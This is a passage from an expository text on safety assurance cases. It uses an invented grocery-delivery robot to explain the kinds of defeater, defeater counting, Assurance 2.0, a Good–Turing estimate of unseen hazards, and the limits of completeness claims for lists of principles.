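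The method distinguishes three kinds of defeater. The table applies them to the claim that the grocery robot does not force people into the road. The maker supports this claim with trials involving wheelchair users. The details are invented.

| Kind of defeater | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim may be false | The robot may stop on a dropped kerb | The maker changes the robot so that it never waits there, and tests the change |
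| Undermining: the evidence may be wrong | The timer used in the trials may have been faulty | The maker checks the timer against another one |
| Undercutting: the claim may be false even if the evidence is right | Nobody with a white cane took part | The doubt remains |

The team has eliminated two of three defeaters, which is written as 2\|3 in this method. This is a count, not a probability of two-thirds, because one remaining defeater may matter more than many eliminated ones. If somebody thinks of a fourth defeater, the score falls to 2\|4 even though the robot has not changed, so a low score may mean that the team searched thoroughly for defeaters.

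Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also makes the search for defeaters part of the assurance case. Developers should be confident that no credible new information would overturn the argument. They record the defeaters they considered and how they answered them, so that a reviewer does not have to start again. They also identify the remaining doubts and judge whether the risk is acceptable.

For the grocery robot, these methods would replace line 4 of the safety case, "these are the only ways in which the robot could seriously endanger a pedestrian", with a claim that might read "after a thorough search, no known defeater is unanswered, and the remaining doubts are listed and acceptable". A reviewer can check the new claim by reading the record, whereas checking the old one would require already knowing every hazard.

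The new claim is weaker, because a hazard that nobody knows about can still hurt someone. It also gives teams an incentive not to search hard, since a team that hardly looks will have few defeaters to answer. The claim therefore depends heavily on the search being thorough, where before it depended on the list being complete. A certifier should find out who searched, whether they were independent of the maker, and whether any of them use a wheelchair or a white cane.

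Statistics can help a little. Suppose a trial produces 200 reports of near misses, and six kinds of near miss occur only once. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next report will be of a new kind at about 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. If 60 kinds had occurred only once, the estimate would be 30%, and the team would need to keep looking. The estimate applies only to the streets and people in the trial, and it doesn't account for severity, though a rare kind of incident may be the deadliest.

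An approval based on known defeaters must also be provisional. A case written before September 2025 might reasonably have treated a full stop as safe. Anyone who knows about the West Hollywood collision now has a defeater to answer, even if their own robot has never hit anybody.

### Which kinds of completeness survive?

A list of principles can be complete relative to a stated set of concerns. For example, a developer can show that a list addresses every hazard in BS 8611, but not that it addresses every concern anyone could reasonably have.

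A set of principles can be sufficient for a narrow claim in a controlled place. Principles about speed, braking and maintenance might well be enough to ensure that a warehouse robot never hits a worker at more than 2 mph. For a claim as broad as "ethically acceptable" on a public street, a set can be sufficient by definition, as the Overarching Properties are when read broadly, but such a set is of little practical help. A more specific set might happen to be sufficient, but nobody has a way to prove it.

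Determinacy is the easiest to achieve, because one final rule, such as "in any other case, stop and call the operator", settles every case the other rules leave open. The result may be bad in some of those cases, as it would be if the system stopped on a dropped kerb.
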